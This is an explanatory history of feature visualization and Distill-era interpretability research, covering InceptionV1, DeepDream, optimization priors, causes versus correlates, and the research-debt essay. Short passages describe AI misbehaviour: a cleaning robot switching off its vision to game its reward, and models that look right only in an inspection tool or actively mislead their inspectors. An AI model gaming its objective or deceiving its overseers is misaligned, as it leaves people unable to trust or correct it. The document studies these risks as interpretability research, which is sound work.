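# Safety motivations behind feature visualization and Distill-era interpretability, 2015 to 2019

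## Image-classifying networks and what it means to interpret them

Feature visualization is a way of studying an artificial neural network by using optimization to make an image that strongly activates a chosen part of it. It belongs to interpretability, the research that tries to help people understand what a trained network has learned and how it reaches its outputs. Between 2015 and 2019, a small group at Google, some of whom moved to OpenAI during that time, developed the technique on networks that classify photographs. They published much of the work in Distill, an online journal that some of them founded. They wrote about scientific curiosity, art and catching mistakes in trained models as reasons for the work, and by 2019 Chris Olah, the group's best-known member, was arguing that understanding models could help keep very capable AI safe. It takes some care to work out how much safety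 motivated the work at each stage.

### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is a grid of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. An image classifier takes in that grid and outputs a score for each of its categories. The classifiers in this research are convolutional networks, in which each layer applies the same small detectors at every position of the image. A detector in the first layer multiplies each number in a patch a few pixels wide by a weight and adds up the results. Its output, called the activation, is this sum if positive and zero otherwise. Repeating the calculation across the image gives a grid of activations, which are high wherever the detector's pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own detectors to those grids.

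Most of the work concerns one network, InceptionV1. Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) described it in *Going deeper with convolutions* after entering it in that year's ImageNet challenge under the team name GoogLeNet. ImageNet is a very large collection of labelled photographs. The challenge used 1,000 of its categories, with about 1.2 million images for training, 50,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. Some of the categories, such as Siberian husky and Eskimo dog, are hard for people to tell apart. Entrants competed on top-5 error, the share of images whose correct label was not among the classifier's five highest-scoring guesses. Google's team won with 6.67 percent by averaging seven networks over 144 crops of every image. One network with one crop had an error of 10.07 percent, which is the more relevant figure here because the interpretability researchers studied a single network.

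The sizes that Szegedy and colleagues list for each stage show how the data change shape on the way through. (The "mixed" names are the ones the Distill articles use.)

| Stage | Grid of positions | Channels |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 224 × 224 | 3 (red, green, blue) |
| First convolution | 112 × 112 | 64 |
| Second convolution | 56 × 56 | 192 |
| mixed3a, mixed3b | 28 × 28 | 256, 480 |
| mixed4a to mixed4e | 14 × 14 | 512, 512, 512, 528, 832 |
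| mixed5a, mixed5b | 7 × 7 | 832, 1,024 |
| Average over positions | 1 × 1 | 1,024 |
| Class scores | 1 × 1 | 1,000 |

The grid gets coarser mostly because of pooling, which keeps only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood. Meanwhile, the number of detectors grows. Each "mixed" layer runs a pooling branch alongside detectors that cover 1 × 1, 3 × 3 and 5 × 5 positions, then stacks all the outputs. In mixed3a, the four branches contribute 64, 128, 32 and 32 channels, for the total of 256 shown in the table.

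*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) represents one layer's activations as a cube, and the main terms refer to different slices of it. The layer mixed4c, for example, has 14 × 14 positions and 512 channels. A channel is one detector together with its activations at all 196 positions. A neuron is one detector at one position, so the layer has 100,352 neurons. An activation vector is the list of 512 numbers at a single position, which records everything the layer detected in that part of the photograph. These terms are used somewhat loosely. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) refers to the same neurons running on every patch, using "neuron" to mean a channel.

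At the end of the network, each class gets a weighted sum of the 1,024 averaged activations. That sum is the class's logit, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, describe as the evidence for the class. A last step, the softmax, turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If z_k is the logit of class k, its probability is

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

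where the sum runs over all the classes. The difference between logits and probabilities matters more than it might seem to. Take three classes with logits 2, 1 and 0: the softmax gives the first about 67 percent. Now lower the other two logits by one each. The first class rises to about 84 percent, although the evidence for it has not changed at all. Anyone who wants to know what counts in favour of a class therefore has a reason to look at its logit.

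The gradient of any number the network computes lists how fast that number changes with each quantity it depends on. During training, the number is a measure of error on labelled images and the quantities are the weights. The training program repeatedly computes the gradient and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Interpretability researchers run the same calculation on a finished network, but they hold the weights fixed and calculate how a logit, or the activation of a neuron deep inside the network, would respond to a change in the pixels or in an earlier layer.

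Image-classifying networks need interpreting because their designers don't choose what the channels detect. Szegedy and colleagues gave the layer mixed4c 512 channels, but training determined what each would detect. The historian of science Miller notes in *DeepDream* that engineers once had to design such filters by hand, whereas a convolutional network learns them during training. The learned detectors do seem to follow an order across layers. Carter and colleagues found mostly textures and simple patterns in an early layer such as mixed3b. In mixed4c they found things like eyes, leaves and water, which many classes share, and by mixed5b the detectors line up fairly closely with the output classes.

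Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues chose InceptionV1 for their demonstrations because its neurons seemed "unusually semantically meaningful", though they did not yet know why. A method that gives clear pictures on this network might give less clear ones on another, and this caution applies to nearly everything that follows.

### Two questions about a trained network

In 2017, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sorted much of interpretability into two threads, feature visualization and attribution. Researchers use feature visualization to study what a network, or some part of it, responds to. The result is an image, which they usually make by starting from noise and adjusting the pixels to raise an activation. They use attribution to study which parts of a particular example were responsible for the network's result. This produces a set of scores, which they often display as a saliency map, a heatmap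 over the photograph. The terms were not yet settled, and the three researchers noted that some papers had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution.

Suppose the network labels a photograph "Labrador retriever". Feature visualization can show that a certain channel responds to floppy ears in general, but not whether floppy ears contributed to this label. Attribution estimates how much the channel's activation raised the Labrador logit for this photograph. But attribution to the pixels alone would only highlight a region around the dog's head, and a viewer could not tell whether the ear, the fur or the collar made the difference. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues combined the two methods for roughly this reason.

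Feature visualization and attribution also go wrong in different ways. An optimized image can contain patterns that excite a channel but rarely appear in real photographs. An attribution method has to divide credit among parts that may only have an effect together, and by 2018 there was evidence that many such methods were unreliable. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote that feature visualization by itself would "never give a completely satisfactory understanding".

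### What safety meant in these years

The term "AI safety" covered several different worries between 2014 and 2019, and interpretability bears on them in different ways. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents the most practical version. It defines an accident as a case where a designer had a task in mind but the system did something harmful and unexpected. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot. If the robot's reward depends on seeing no mess, it might switch off its own vision because the designer specified the wrong objective. Accidents can also come from faulty learning when the objective is correct. For example, habits the robot picked up in an office could be dangerous on a factory floor.

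Looking inside a network has the most obvious appeal when the network may have learned the wrong thing. If every husky in the training photographs stood on snow, the network could learn to respond to snow and still score well on test photographs from the same source. Safety researchers call a stand-in like this a proxy. Accuracy figures would not reveal it until the network was tested on a photograph of a husky indoors, but examining what drives the "husky" logit might reveal it earlier.

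Oversight means people checking and correcting what an AI system does, during training or in use. Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with how much human effort it takes, since having a person judge every action a robot takes is impractical. Two years later, Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues raised a different concern, that a model may have a fault that never shows in the situations where people are giving feedback, or one too subtle for a reviewer to spot.

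Another worry was that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do roughly any intellectual task that a person can, might pursue aims different from those of the people who built it. Researchers use the term "alignment" for getting a system to pursue its developers' intended aims. Amodei and colleagues kept some distance from this discussion. They credited the Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute with work on very advanced AI, but thought that one "need not invoke these extreme scenarios" to talk usefully about accidents. By 2019, according to the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, Olah was engaging with the AGI question directly. In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Hubinger (2019) set out Olah's thinking after long exchanges with him, and warned readers that the post was an interpretation of what Olah believed.

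Deception had two meanings in this literature. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues pointed out that if developers train a model until it looks right in an interpretability tool, it may look right only in that tool. This requires no intent on the model's part, because training favours whatever scores well. Hubinger's post also considers a stronger form, in which a capable model actively works to mislead its inspectors, and excludes this case when describing how inspection before release could help. InceptionV1 takes no actions and has no plans to conceal, so interpreting it successfully provides little evidence about how well the same tools would work on a model that tried to mislead its inspectors.

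Explainable AI, a neighbouring field, aimed largely to earn users' trust by giving them understandable reasons for a system's decisions. Addressing the safety concerns requires something closer to an inspection, in which an expert looks for reasons to distrust a model that appears to work.

*Concrete Problems* gives little support for reading the 2019 arguments back into the earlier work. Understanding what complicated systems are doing is not among its five research problems, and "transparency" gets a single line near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy and fairness. Olah, one of the two lead authors, was plainly thinking about safety by 2016 and was separately working on visualization, but the paper doesn't present visualization as a means to safety.

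### Who worked where

Olah dropped out of university and worked on machine learning independently before getting an internship at Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him. *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), the blog post that first brought this work wide attention, lists him as a software engineering intern. The byline of *Concrete Problems* places him at Google Brain in June 2016, and Olah and Satyanarayan (2018), which announced the *Building Blocks* article on Google's research blog, gives his title as research scientist. Within a year he had moved to OpenAI, where he worked with Google researchers on activation atlases, which OpenAI presented in March 2019. Hubinger's post later that year describes him as the leader of OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team.

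Olah's website also lists him as a co-founder of Distill and of the AI company Anthropic. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that he leads Anthropic's interpretability research. Dario Amodei, another Anthropic co-founder and his fellow lead author on *Concrete Problems*, has called him one of the first to attempt a systematic programme for understanding the inner workings of neural networks. Amodei is praising a colleague, and he acknowledges that his view of this history reflects what he happened to see at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

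Alexander Mordvintsev came to the subject from computer vision. In May 2015 he was a Google engineer in Zurich on the SafeSearch team, which keeps spam and pornography out of search results. Miller writes that Mordvintsev's experiments with neural networks were not part of his official duties. Those experiments led to DeepDream, the image-making program he is best known for. *Alexander Mordvintsev*, a profile in the archive of the computer-graphics society SIGGRAPH, lists his affiliation as Google Research in Switzerland.

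Shan Carter helped design the *Building Blocks* interfaces, then wrote most of the activation atlas article and ran most of its experiments. In the Google research blog post that introduced the atlases, Carter signed as a software engineer at Google AI (Carter, 2019). Ludwig Schubert co-wrote *Feature Visualization* and produced its appendix, which pictures every channel of InceptionV1. By March 2019 he was also at OpenAI. Nick Cammarata appears in the atlas article only among those thanked for feedback. He contributed more to the Clarity team's later research on circuits, small groups of connected neurons inside a network, which the team began publishing in 2020.

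## From DeepDream to feature visualization, 2015 to 2017

The method behind DeepDream was older than DeepDream. Researchers had been optimizing images to excite parts of neural networks since at least 2009. The procedure usually starts from an image of random noise. A program runs the image through a trained network, records the activation of interest, and computes the gradient of that activation with respect to the pixels. It then changes every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the activation and repeats the calculation on the new image, often for thousands of steps. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the technique, write one step as

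x_{t+1} = x_t + ε · ∂a(x_t)/∂x_t

where x_t is the image after t steps, a is the activation and ε is the step size.

The program can raise the activation of a single neuron, or of a channel at all positions together, which fills the image with the pattern that excites the channel. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert made most of the images in *Feature Visualization* the second way. To picture a whole class, the program raises the class's logit. DeepDream raises the activations of an entire layer.

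### Precursors in Montreal and Oxford

In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (2009), Erhan, Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal looked for the image that most activates a unit, among all images of a fixed norm (the square root of the summed squares of the pixel values). Without such a limit, a program could often keep raising the activation just by scaling up the whole image. They wanted to avoid the problems of the obvious alternative, searching a dataset for the images that activate the unit most. A researcher who does that still has to decide how many images to keep and work out what they have in common. Only part of each image may have mattered, and inspection doesn't easily show which part.

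Their networks were small and had learned, without labels, from 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. They ran the optimization from nine random starting points for each unit and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern. With 20 × 20 pixel patches, the runs no longer produced similar patterns. They suspected that the method had worked because the data were so simple.

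Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, got recognizable images from a network trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They maximized

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c(I) is the logit of class c for image I, and the second term penalizes large pixel values. They chose the logit because a program can raise a class's probability by pushing the other logits down, as in the three-class example above. When they tried the probability anyway, the images were worse. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert later had the same experience, but they allowed for another explanation, that the softmax simply makes the optimization harder. Nguyen and colleagues favour the logarithm of the probability, which they found easier to optimize than the probability itself.

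### DeepDream and the dumbbells

In their June 2015 post, Mordvintsev and colleagues began with the ordinary version of the method, changing an image of noise to raise the network's score for "banana". This didn't work very well until they also required the image to have statistics like those of a natural photograph, such as correlations between neighbouring pixels.

They then used the images to check what a network had learned. A fork needs a handle and two to four tines, while its colour and orientation shouldn't matter, and a picture of the network's "fork" could show whether it had learned the right features. When one of their networks generated images of dumbbells, they came with a weightlifter's muscular arms attached. They suggested that the network might never have been shown a photograph of a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help correct such mistakes.

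This example is appealing but thin. The post shows four images from one unnamed network and reports no test on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor, which the network might have classified correctly. The images are a good reason to run that test.

DeepDream starts from a photograph and amplifies whatever a chosen layer already detects in it. The objective is the sum of the layer's squared activations, Σ a_i², whose gradient is 2 Σ a_i · ∂a_i/∂x, so each detector's effect on the image is weighted by its current activation. If part of a cloud slightly excites a bird detector, the next step makes that part more birdlike, which excites the detector further. Mordvintsev and his co-authors summarized the instruction as "Whatever you see there, I want more of it!" Their network had trained mostly on images of animals, so animals appeared everywhere. Early layers produced strokes and ornament-like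 patterns, and horizons tended to fill with towers and pagodas.

A DeepDream image mixes the effects of many detectors and depends heavily on the starting photograph, so it reveals little about any one detector. Olah and Satyanarayan later described the 2017 feature visualization work, in their blog post on *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, as using the same techniques to show what individual neurons do.

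### Why simple optimization produces noise

Without restrictions, the procedure mostly produces fine-grained static. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image that looks like nothing to a person, but a network classifies it as "bell pepper" with high activation.

These patterns seem closely related to adversarial examples, which Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found by a similar optimization in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They started from a correctly classified photograph and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. They could get AlexNet, an earlier ImageNet classifier, to label photographs of various things "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was hardly visible, at about 0.0065 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. Feature visualization usually starts from noise instead of a photograph, but both procedures follow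 gradients through the same network and can exploit the same weaknesses.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah explained in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (2016) that some of the noise comes from the network's architecture. If a detector three pixels wide moves along the image two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 fall inside two windows, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 fall inside only one. Other things being equal, the gradient is twice as large at the shared pixels, and in two dimensions the difference can reach a factor of four. Over several layers, this uneven overlap can compound into checkerboards at different scales. Max pooling, which passes the gradient back only to the position with the largest activation, probably adds a less regular pattern. Even so, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that they didn't fully understand why the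 noise forms.

Two years later, a finding about adversarial examples made it harder to dismiss the noise as junk. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) traced such examples to patterns that help predict the label but are brittle and mean nothing to people. In one experiment, the researchers altered images so that a network would misclassify them, labelled the images with those wrong classes, and trained new networks on them. The new networks still learned to classify ordinary photographs. If the same holds for feature visualization, removing the noise may also remove part of what the network uses. This explanation is probably incomplete, since *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates adversarial examples that use predictive patterns from others that look like blind spots of one particular set of weights. Someone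 looking at a noisy image can't easily tell which kind of pattern it contains.

### Getting rid of the noise

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert arranged the remedies on a spectrum by how strongly they restrict the image. With no restriction, the result is adversarial static. At the other extreme, a researcher allows only images from a dataset, which amounts to searching the dataset for examples.

Frequency penalties are among the less restrictive methods. A common one, total variation, subtracts the sum of the differences between neighbouring pixels, multiplied by a weight, from the objective. Blurring the image slightly at each step has a similar effect. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), which appeared in the same month as the DeepDream post, combined several new penalties and operations to get clearer images. Penalizing fine detail also penalizes real edges,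 though a bilateral filter, which smooths an image while preserving strong edges, helps somewhat.

Another remedy is to randomly shift, resize or rotate the image before each step, so that the pattern has to excite the unit under all of these changes. Checkerboard noise depends on how the pixels line up with the detector's two-pixel strides, so much of it cancels out when the alignment changes at each step. Moving an ear or a wheel by a few pixels has little effect on it. DeepDream already used random shifts, known as jitter.

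Learned priors restrict the image much more. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* uses a second network, a generator trained to produce realistic images from a short list of numbers. The program adjusts this list (4,096 numbers long in one version) instead of adjusting the pixels directly. The results look almost like photographs, but a viewer may not be able to tell whether a detail came from the network under study or from the generator. Nguyen and two colleagues, who all helped develop the method, raise this problem. They also report that their generator could produce blurry, cut-up and wrongly coloured images, so it doesn't force every image to look realistic.

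The biggest technical contribution of the 2017 article was a change in how the program represents the image. Any image is a sum of waves, from broad gradations to pixel-level detail, and in natural photographs the broad waves are much stronger. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized the waves directly, in the Fourier basis, after scaling each one by its typical strength. If s is that strength and z is the number the program adjusts, the wave contributes s · z to the image. The gradient for z is s times the gradient for the wave, so an ordinary gradient step changes the wave in proportion to s². A fine wave with a tenth of the typical strength of a broad one therefore changes a hundred times more slowly for the same gradient. Red, green and blue values also tend to rise and fall together in photographs, so the researchers measured these correlations in the training set and optimized combinations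 of colours that vary independently.

This change of representation, called preconditioning, rules out no images and leaves the highest-scoring ones the same, but the program takes a different route and may settle on a different image. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert weren't sure whether it only speeds up the search or also acts as a restriction. Images from ordinary optimization kept improving with exponentially more steps, which suggested that the ordinary method was just slow. But the new representation reduced noise even when every other remedy was switched off.

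For most images in the article they used the Fourier representation with decorrelated colours and ran 2,560 steps of Adam, an optimizer that adapts the step size for each quantity, at a learning rate of 0.05. At each step, the program:

- padded the image by 16 pixels and shifted it by up to 16
- scaled it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05
- rotated it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5
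- shifted it again by up to 8 pixels and cropped the padding.

Their code became part of Lucid, a library that Google released in March 2018.

Much of this recipe is still in use. *Probing the Probes* (2025) applies the 2017 random transformations, noting that plain optimization often gives high-frequency artifacts. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) describes 2,048 steps of Adam in a Fourier representation. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) pictures groups of neurons with MACO, a stricter successor that fixes the strength of every wave and adjusts only its phase, which determines where its peaks fall. But *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) found that existing methods still often give repetitive, unrecognizable images, and proposed matching the statistics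 of a network's activations on real images instead.

### One picture per unit is too few

A clear image can still be misleading, because optimization tends to produce one extreme example of what activates a unit. A dog detector should respond to both close-ups of faces and whole dogs in profile, but the image may show only a face.

To get a wider range, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert optimized several images together and added a diversity term that rewards differences between them. For each image they computed a table G, in which

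G_ij = Σ_{x,y} layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j]

This number is large when channels i and j are strongly active at the same positions, so the table roughly summarizes the image's texture. The diversity term is the negative of the cosine similarity between these tables, summed over all pairs of images. Cosine similarity is 1 when two tables have the same proportions and falls as their proportions diverge. The program increases the diversity term along with the unit's activation.

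Adding the diversity term can change how a unit is interpreted. The single optimized image for unit 143 in the layer mixed4a contains two eyes and downward-curving edges, so a reader might well think the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads. With the diversity term, some of the images have no eyes and one has edges that curve upward, but they all share the texture of fur. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked the fur interpretation against photographs from the dataset and found it broadly right. One photograph showed a spoon whose texture and colour were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

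The term pushes the images to differ, which can introduce unrelated details, including eyes, and divide things unnaturally. Unit 9 in mixed5a, for instance, responds to many kinds of balls, but the diverse images don't cleanly separate soccer balls from golf balls. For other units, the diverse images showed a mixture of unrelated things, such as animal faces and car bodies.

### Does optimization separate causes from correlates?

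The main argument for optimizing images instead of collecting real examples, which is much easier, is that optimization "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes". If the photographs that most strongly activate a unit all show a bird on a branch, the unit might respond to the bird, the branch or both. An optimized image with a bird and no branch would suggest that the unit responds to the bird.

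As a simple example, suppose each image has only two pixels, x₁ and x₂, with values between 0 and 1, and that the two values are equal in every image in the dataset. Neuron A has activation 5x₁, and neuron B has activation 2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂. The top dataset image for both is (1, 1), with an activation of 5. Because the two neurons have the same activation on every image in the dataset, a researcher can't tell them apart by collecting more examples from it.

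Optimization now starts from a random image, (0.2, 0.3), with a step size of 0.1 and pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The gradient for neuron A is (5, 0), so the image moves to (0.7, 0.3) and then to (1, 0.3). Pixel 2 stays at 0.3, which is noise from the random start. The gradient for neuron B is (2.5, 2.5), and the image reaches (1, 1) after four steps. Subtracting a penalty on large pixel values like Simonyan's, x₁² + x₂², from the objective brings the 0.3 in A's image down to 0. A's image is then (1, 0) and B's is still (1, 1), so the claim is correct on this toy problem.

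It fails once the optimization includes knowledge of what natural images look like. In this dataset the pixels always match, so a realistic image should have matching pixels. Subtract a further penalty of c(x₁ − x₂)², where c sets how strongly the program insists on realism. The best image for neuron A now has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = c/(1 + c):

| Strength of the realism penalty, c | Image for neuron A | Image for neuron B |
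|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 0.1 | (1, 0.09) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| 9 | (1, 0.9) | (1, 1) |

Neuron A's activation does not depend on pixel 2 and is 5 in every row. The penalty alone has brought pixel 2 back, and by the last row a viewer could hardly tell the two neurons apart. With real photographs, a smoothness penalty links only neighbouring pixels, so it does limited damage. A generator trained on photographs has learned which objects appear together, so it could add a branch for the bird even if the unit does not respond to branches.

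The arms in the dumbbell images probably came from the network, because the 2015 prior concerned fairly local statistics and could hardly have produced an arm by itself.

The tension remains in recent work. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, propose drawing images from the distribution

q(x) = p(x) · exp(β s(x)) / Z

where p(x) is how probable an image is in nature, s(x) is the activation, β sets how strongly to favour high activations, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. They do this with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by gradually removing noise. It is a principled way to get images that are both natural and strongly activating. But in the two-pixel world p(1, 0) is zero, so q(1, 0) is zero too, however large β is. Zhou and his co-authors count an explanation as faithful if its images activate the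 feature strongly. The image (1, 1) passes that test for neuron A and still doesn't reveal which pixel matters.

In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid the trade-off by changing the network. They trained classifiers on the worst small distortion of each image, so that tiny changes could no longer flip the answer. Optimizing images on these networks produced recognizable patterns without penalties or transformations. The advantage is that nothing in these images comes from a prior added during visualization. But the method doesn't help someone who has to inspect an ordinary network, because the robust network may have learned different things.

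The word "cause" is also somewhat ambiguous. Adversarial static causes a neuron to fire in the sense that adding it raises the activation, but researchers remove it because they want the causes that operate on real photographs. The eyes in the first image of unit 143 may well have raised the activation too, although the unit fires without them. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, applied feature visualization to a model that predicts human brain activity. Their optimized images for a face-responsive region raised its predicted activity about four times as much as a natural photograph of a face did. They interpret the images as extreme stimuli rather than typical examples of what the region responds to.

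So an optimized image made with weak restrictions is decent evidence that its contents can drive a unit, but weaker evidence about what usually does. *Curve Detectors*, a later Distill article, uses such images to argue that certain neurons respond to curves themselves and not to something that accompanies curves. Its argument rests partly on the fact that optimizing for these neurons produces curves. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested whether such images help people predict what a unit will do in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, and found no substantial advantage over real photographs.

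### Looking for wrongly learned cues

The distinction between causes and correlates matters most to someone auditing a model (inspecting it for problems before anyone relies on it). In the previous section's example of huskies on snow, the photographs with the highest "husky" scores will look fine whether the network uses the dog or the background, because they all contain both, as in the two-pixel problem. An optimized image isn't limited to combinations that occur in the data, so it could show snow with hardly any dog in it if the network relies on the background.

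Nguyen and colleagues describe a similar case. They optimized images to make a captioning network produce the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches and trees with no birds. They then tried a real photograph of a bird on a branch. The network captioned it correctly, but still mentioned a bird after they removed the bird in Photoshop. This goes further than the dumbbell example because the edited photograph tests the suspicion directly. The result also favours strong priors, since the optimized images came from a learned generator, which evidently didn't add birds.

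In their second example, a software bug swaps the colour channels of every image before it reaches the network. Accuracy figures and heatmaps might not reveal the bug, but the optimized images come out in the swapped colours.

An auditor using these images can report a fault that doesn't exist or miss a real one. With a strong prior, snow may appear in the "husky" image only because the generator learned that huskies and snow go together. With a weak prior, the snow may be obscured by noise, or the optimization may settle on another facet of the class and never show it. The auditor can easily check a suspicious image by editing the suspected cue out of a few photographs and running the network again. An image that looks fine gives the auditor no cue to test, and it doesn't rule out a fault.

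## The journal Distill and the idea of research debt, 2017 to 2021

*Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, a journal that Olah co-edited and had launched with Carter less than a year earlier, in March 2017. They created it for explanations and interactive articles about machine learning, which other journals and conferences had little room for. Their stated reasons at the time concerned how researchers understand one another's work. One of the funders gave a safety rationale, and one also appears in a later account of Olah's own views.

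### The cost of understanding

*Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017), an essay published the week Distill launched, compared learning a field to climbing a mountain. Researchers who reach the top add a few stones, so the next person has further to climb. Olah and Carter thought much of the climb was avoidable and existed because earlier researchers had left their ideas half explained, although people tend to take its length as a sign of how much the field has achieved. They called this problem research debt, after the programmers' term "technical debt", which describes how hurried code saves time now but creates more work later.

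Some of this debt is bad writing. But often nobody has developed an idea beyond its first rough version, or a field is stuck with the first notation anyone invented. Their example from physics is that an object with extra electrons counts as negative. Experts mostly notice the debt as noise, because there are too many papers and it takes work to tell whether any one is worth reading.

The argument rests on a simple count of effort. If an explanation takes its author a hours to write and each reader b hours to understand, then with N readers the total is

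a + bN

The author pays a once, however many people read the result, while the second term grows with every reader. Extra work on the explanation raises a and lowers b. Suppose an author can write up a result in 10 hours and leave each reader with 3 hours of work, or spend 100 hours and get that down to 2:

| Readers | Quick version, 10 + 3N hours | Careful version, 100 + 2N hours |
|---|---|---|
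| 10 | 40 | 120 |
| 90 | 280 | 280 |
| 1,000 | 3,010 | 2,100 |
| 100,000 | 300,010 | 200,100 |

The careful version wastes time if it has fewer than 90 readers, but with far more readers, even a tiny improvement is worth a lot. Olah's average blog post had over 100,000 readers, and according to the essay, saving each of them one second would save about 30 hours.

The same calculation shows how large a field can get while everyone still keeps up with everyone else's work. If each of N researchers explains one result a year and reads about all the others, each spends a + b(N − 1) hours. With 500 hours a year available for this, the quick style supports a field of 164 people and the careful style 201. Beyond that size, people specialize to cope, and the field splits into groups that no longer follow each other's work.

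In this made-up field of 201 people, a researcher who switches from quick to careful spends 90 more hours and saves the other 200 people an hour each, but gets none of the saved time. Everyone would be better off if everyone switched, but nobody has much reason to go first.

The model treats the number of readers as fixed, although a better explanation usually attracts more of them. It also counts only hours, so a clear explanation that misleads readers scores very well. This is a problem for researchers whose explanations often consist of attractive pictures.

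### Distillation without distillers

Olah and Carter called the remedy for research debt research distillation. It often changes the idea itself as well as polishing the prose, by finding a better abstraction or a diagram that makes the hard part obvious. They thought this could take as much understanding as the original discovery. If so, a field can't leave the work to non-experts or to a single textbook author.

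Olah and Carter thought so few researchers did distillation mainly because, in their experience, good researchers couldn't justify taking time away from new results. They thought this mattered more than any wish researchers might have to make their work look difficult or keep competitors from catching up. Plenty of people wanted to do distillation, but they had no career path, nowhere to learn it and few role models. The underlying problem was that other researchers didn't regard explaining as a real contribution, and Distill was supposed to give people credit for it.

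### The launch and the prize

Carter and Olah (2017) announced the journal *Distill* on Google's research blog on 20 March, in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind and YC Research, the non-profit research arm of the startup investor Y Combinator. They also planned a prize and tools for making interactive articles. The journal would have peer review and the usual registrations, so that its articles would appear in Google Scholar and hiring committees could count them as publications.

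Nielsen (2017), a member of the journal's steering committee, wrote *Distill*, a launch post for Y Combinator. He wanted readers to be able to change a model inside the article, test a hypothesis and see the result immediately. The first articles were mostly tutorials, on topics such as attention in neural networks and t-SNE, a method for drawing complicated data in two dimensions. A worksheet that Distill later wrote for its reviewers counts better explanations and new interfaces as research contributions, alongside new results.

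The prize had an endowment of $125,000. Distill lists the funders as Olah, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, DeepMind and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. The prize was to give awards of $10,000 each for clear explanations of machine learning, wherever they were published. It was legally separate from the journal.

According to the editors' update in Distill (2018), the prize drew 59 submissions, including lecture series many hours long that the editors had no good way to judge. They had hoped to decide by February 2018, but in August they still hadn't given an award and were aiming for Thanksgiving. Their 2021 retrospective on the whole project didn't mention the prize.

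### What Distill had to do with safety

*Research Debt* makes no safety argument. Its main example of a field in debt is mathematics, and most of its reasoning would apply equally well to chemistry. Distill's partners didn't add a safety argument either. Writing in *Distill*, Brockman and Karpathy (2017) of OpenAI and Mohamed and King (2017) of DeepMind praised clear communication and listed what their organizations would contribute. Nielsen came closest to making a safety argument when he mentioned a connection to "humane AI" among the ideas that most excited him, but he left it for another time.

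Open Philanthropy did give safety reasons. It contributed $25,000, a fifth of the endowment, from its programme on potential risks from advanced AI, and agreed to run the prize. Open Philanthropy's *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning*, the page that records the grant, lists three possible benefits:

- A culture of deeply understanding machine learning systems could make undesirable side effects less likely.
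- The prize could help the grantmaker find researchers who think and write clearly, and who might also be more open to thinking about AI risk.
- Clear explanations could make machine learning more interpretable over time, which could reduce the risks.

The third sounds most like the later case for interpretability, but Open Philanthropy added that it "was not a major consideration" in the decision.

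This is weak support for treating Distill as a safety project. Understanding a method such as t-SNE doesn't explain why a particular trained network labels a photograph "husky". The second benefit is mostly about meeting people. Open Philanthropy also didn't think its money was decisive. It gave a 60 percent chance that the prize would run just as well without the grant, a 30 percent chance that it would run less well and a 10 percent chance that it wouldn't happen. Still, Distill's staff reviewed the page before Open Philanthropy published it, so they knew in 2017 that a funder saw a connection between their work and AI risk.

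Two years later, Hubinger described a much more direct connection in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*. In Hubinger's account, machine learning researchers mostly try things until a benchmark score goes up, and Olah wanted a field that improves models by working out why they work. Many researchers in that field would just catalogue what trained networks contain. Olah's wider case for interpretability as a safety strategy depended partly on the field changing in this way.

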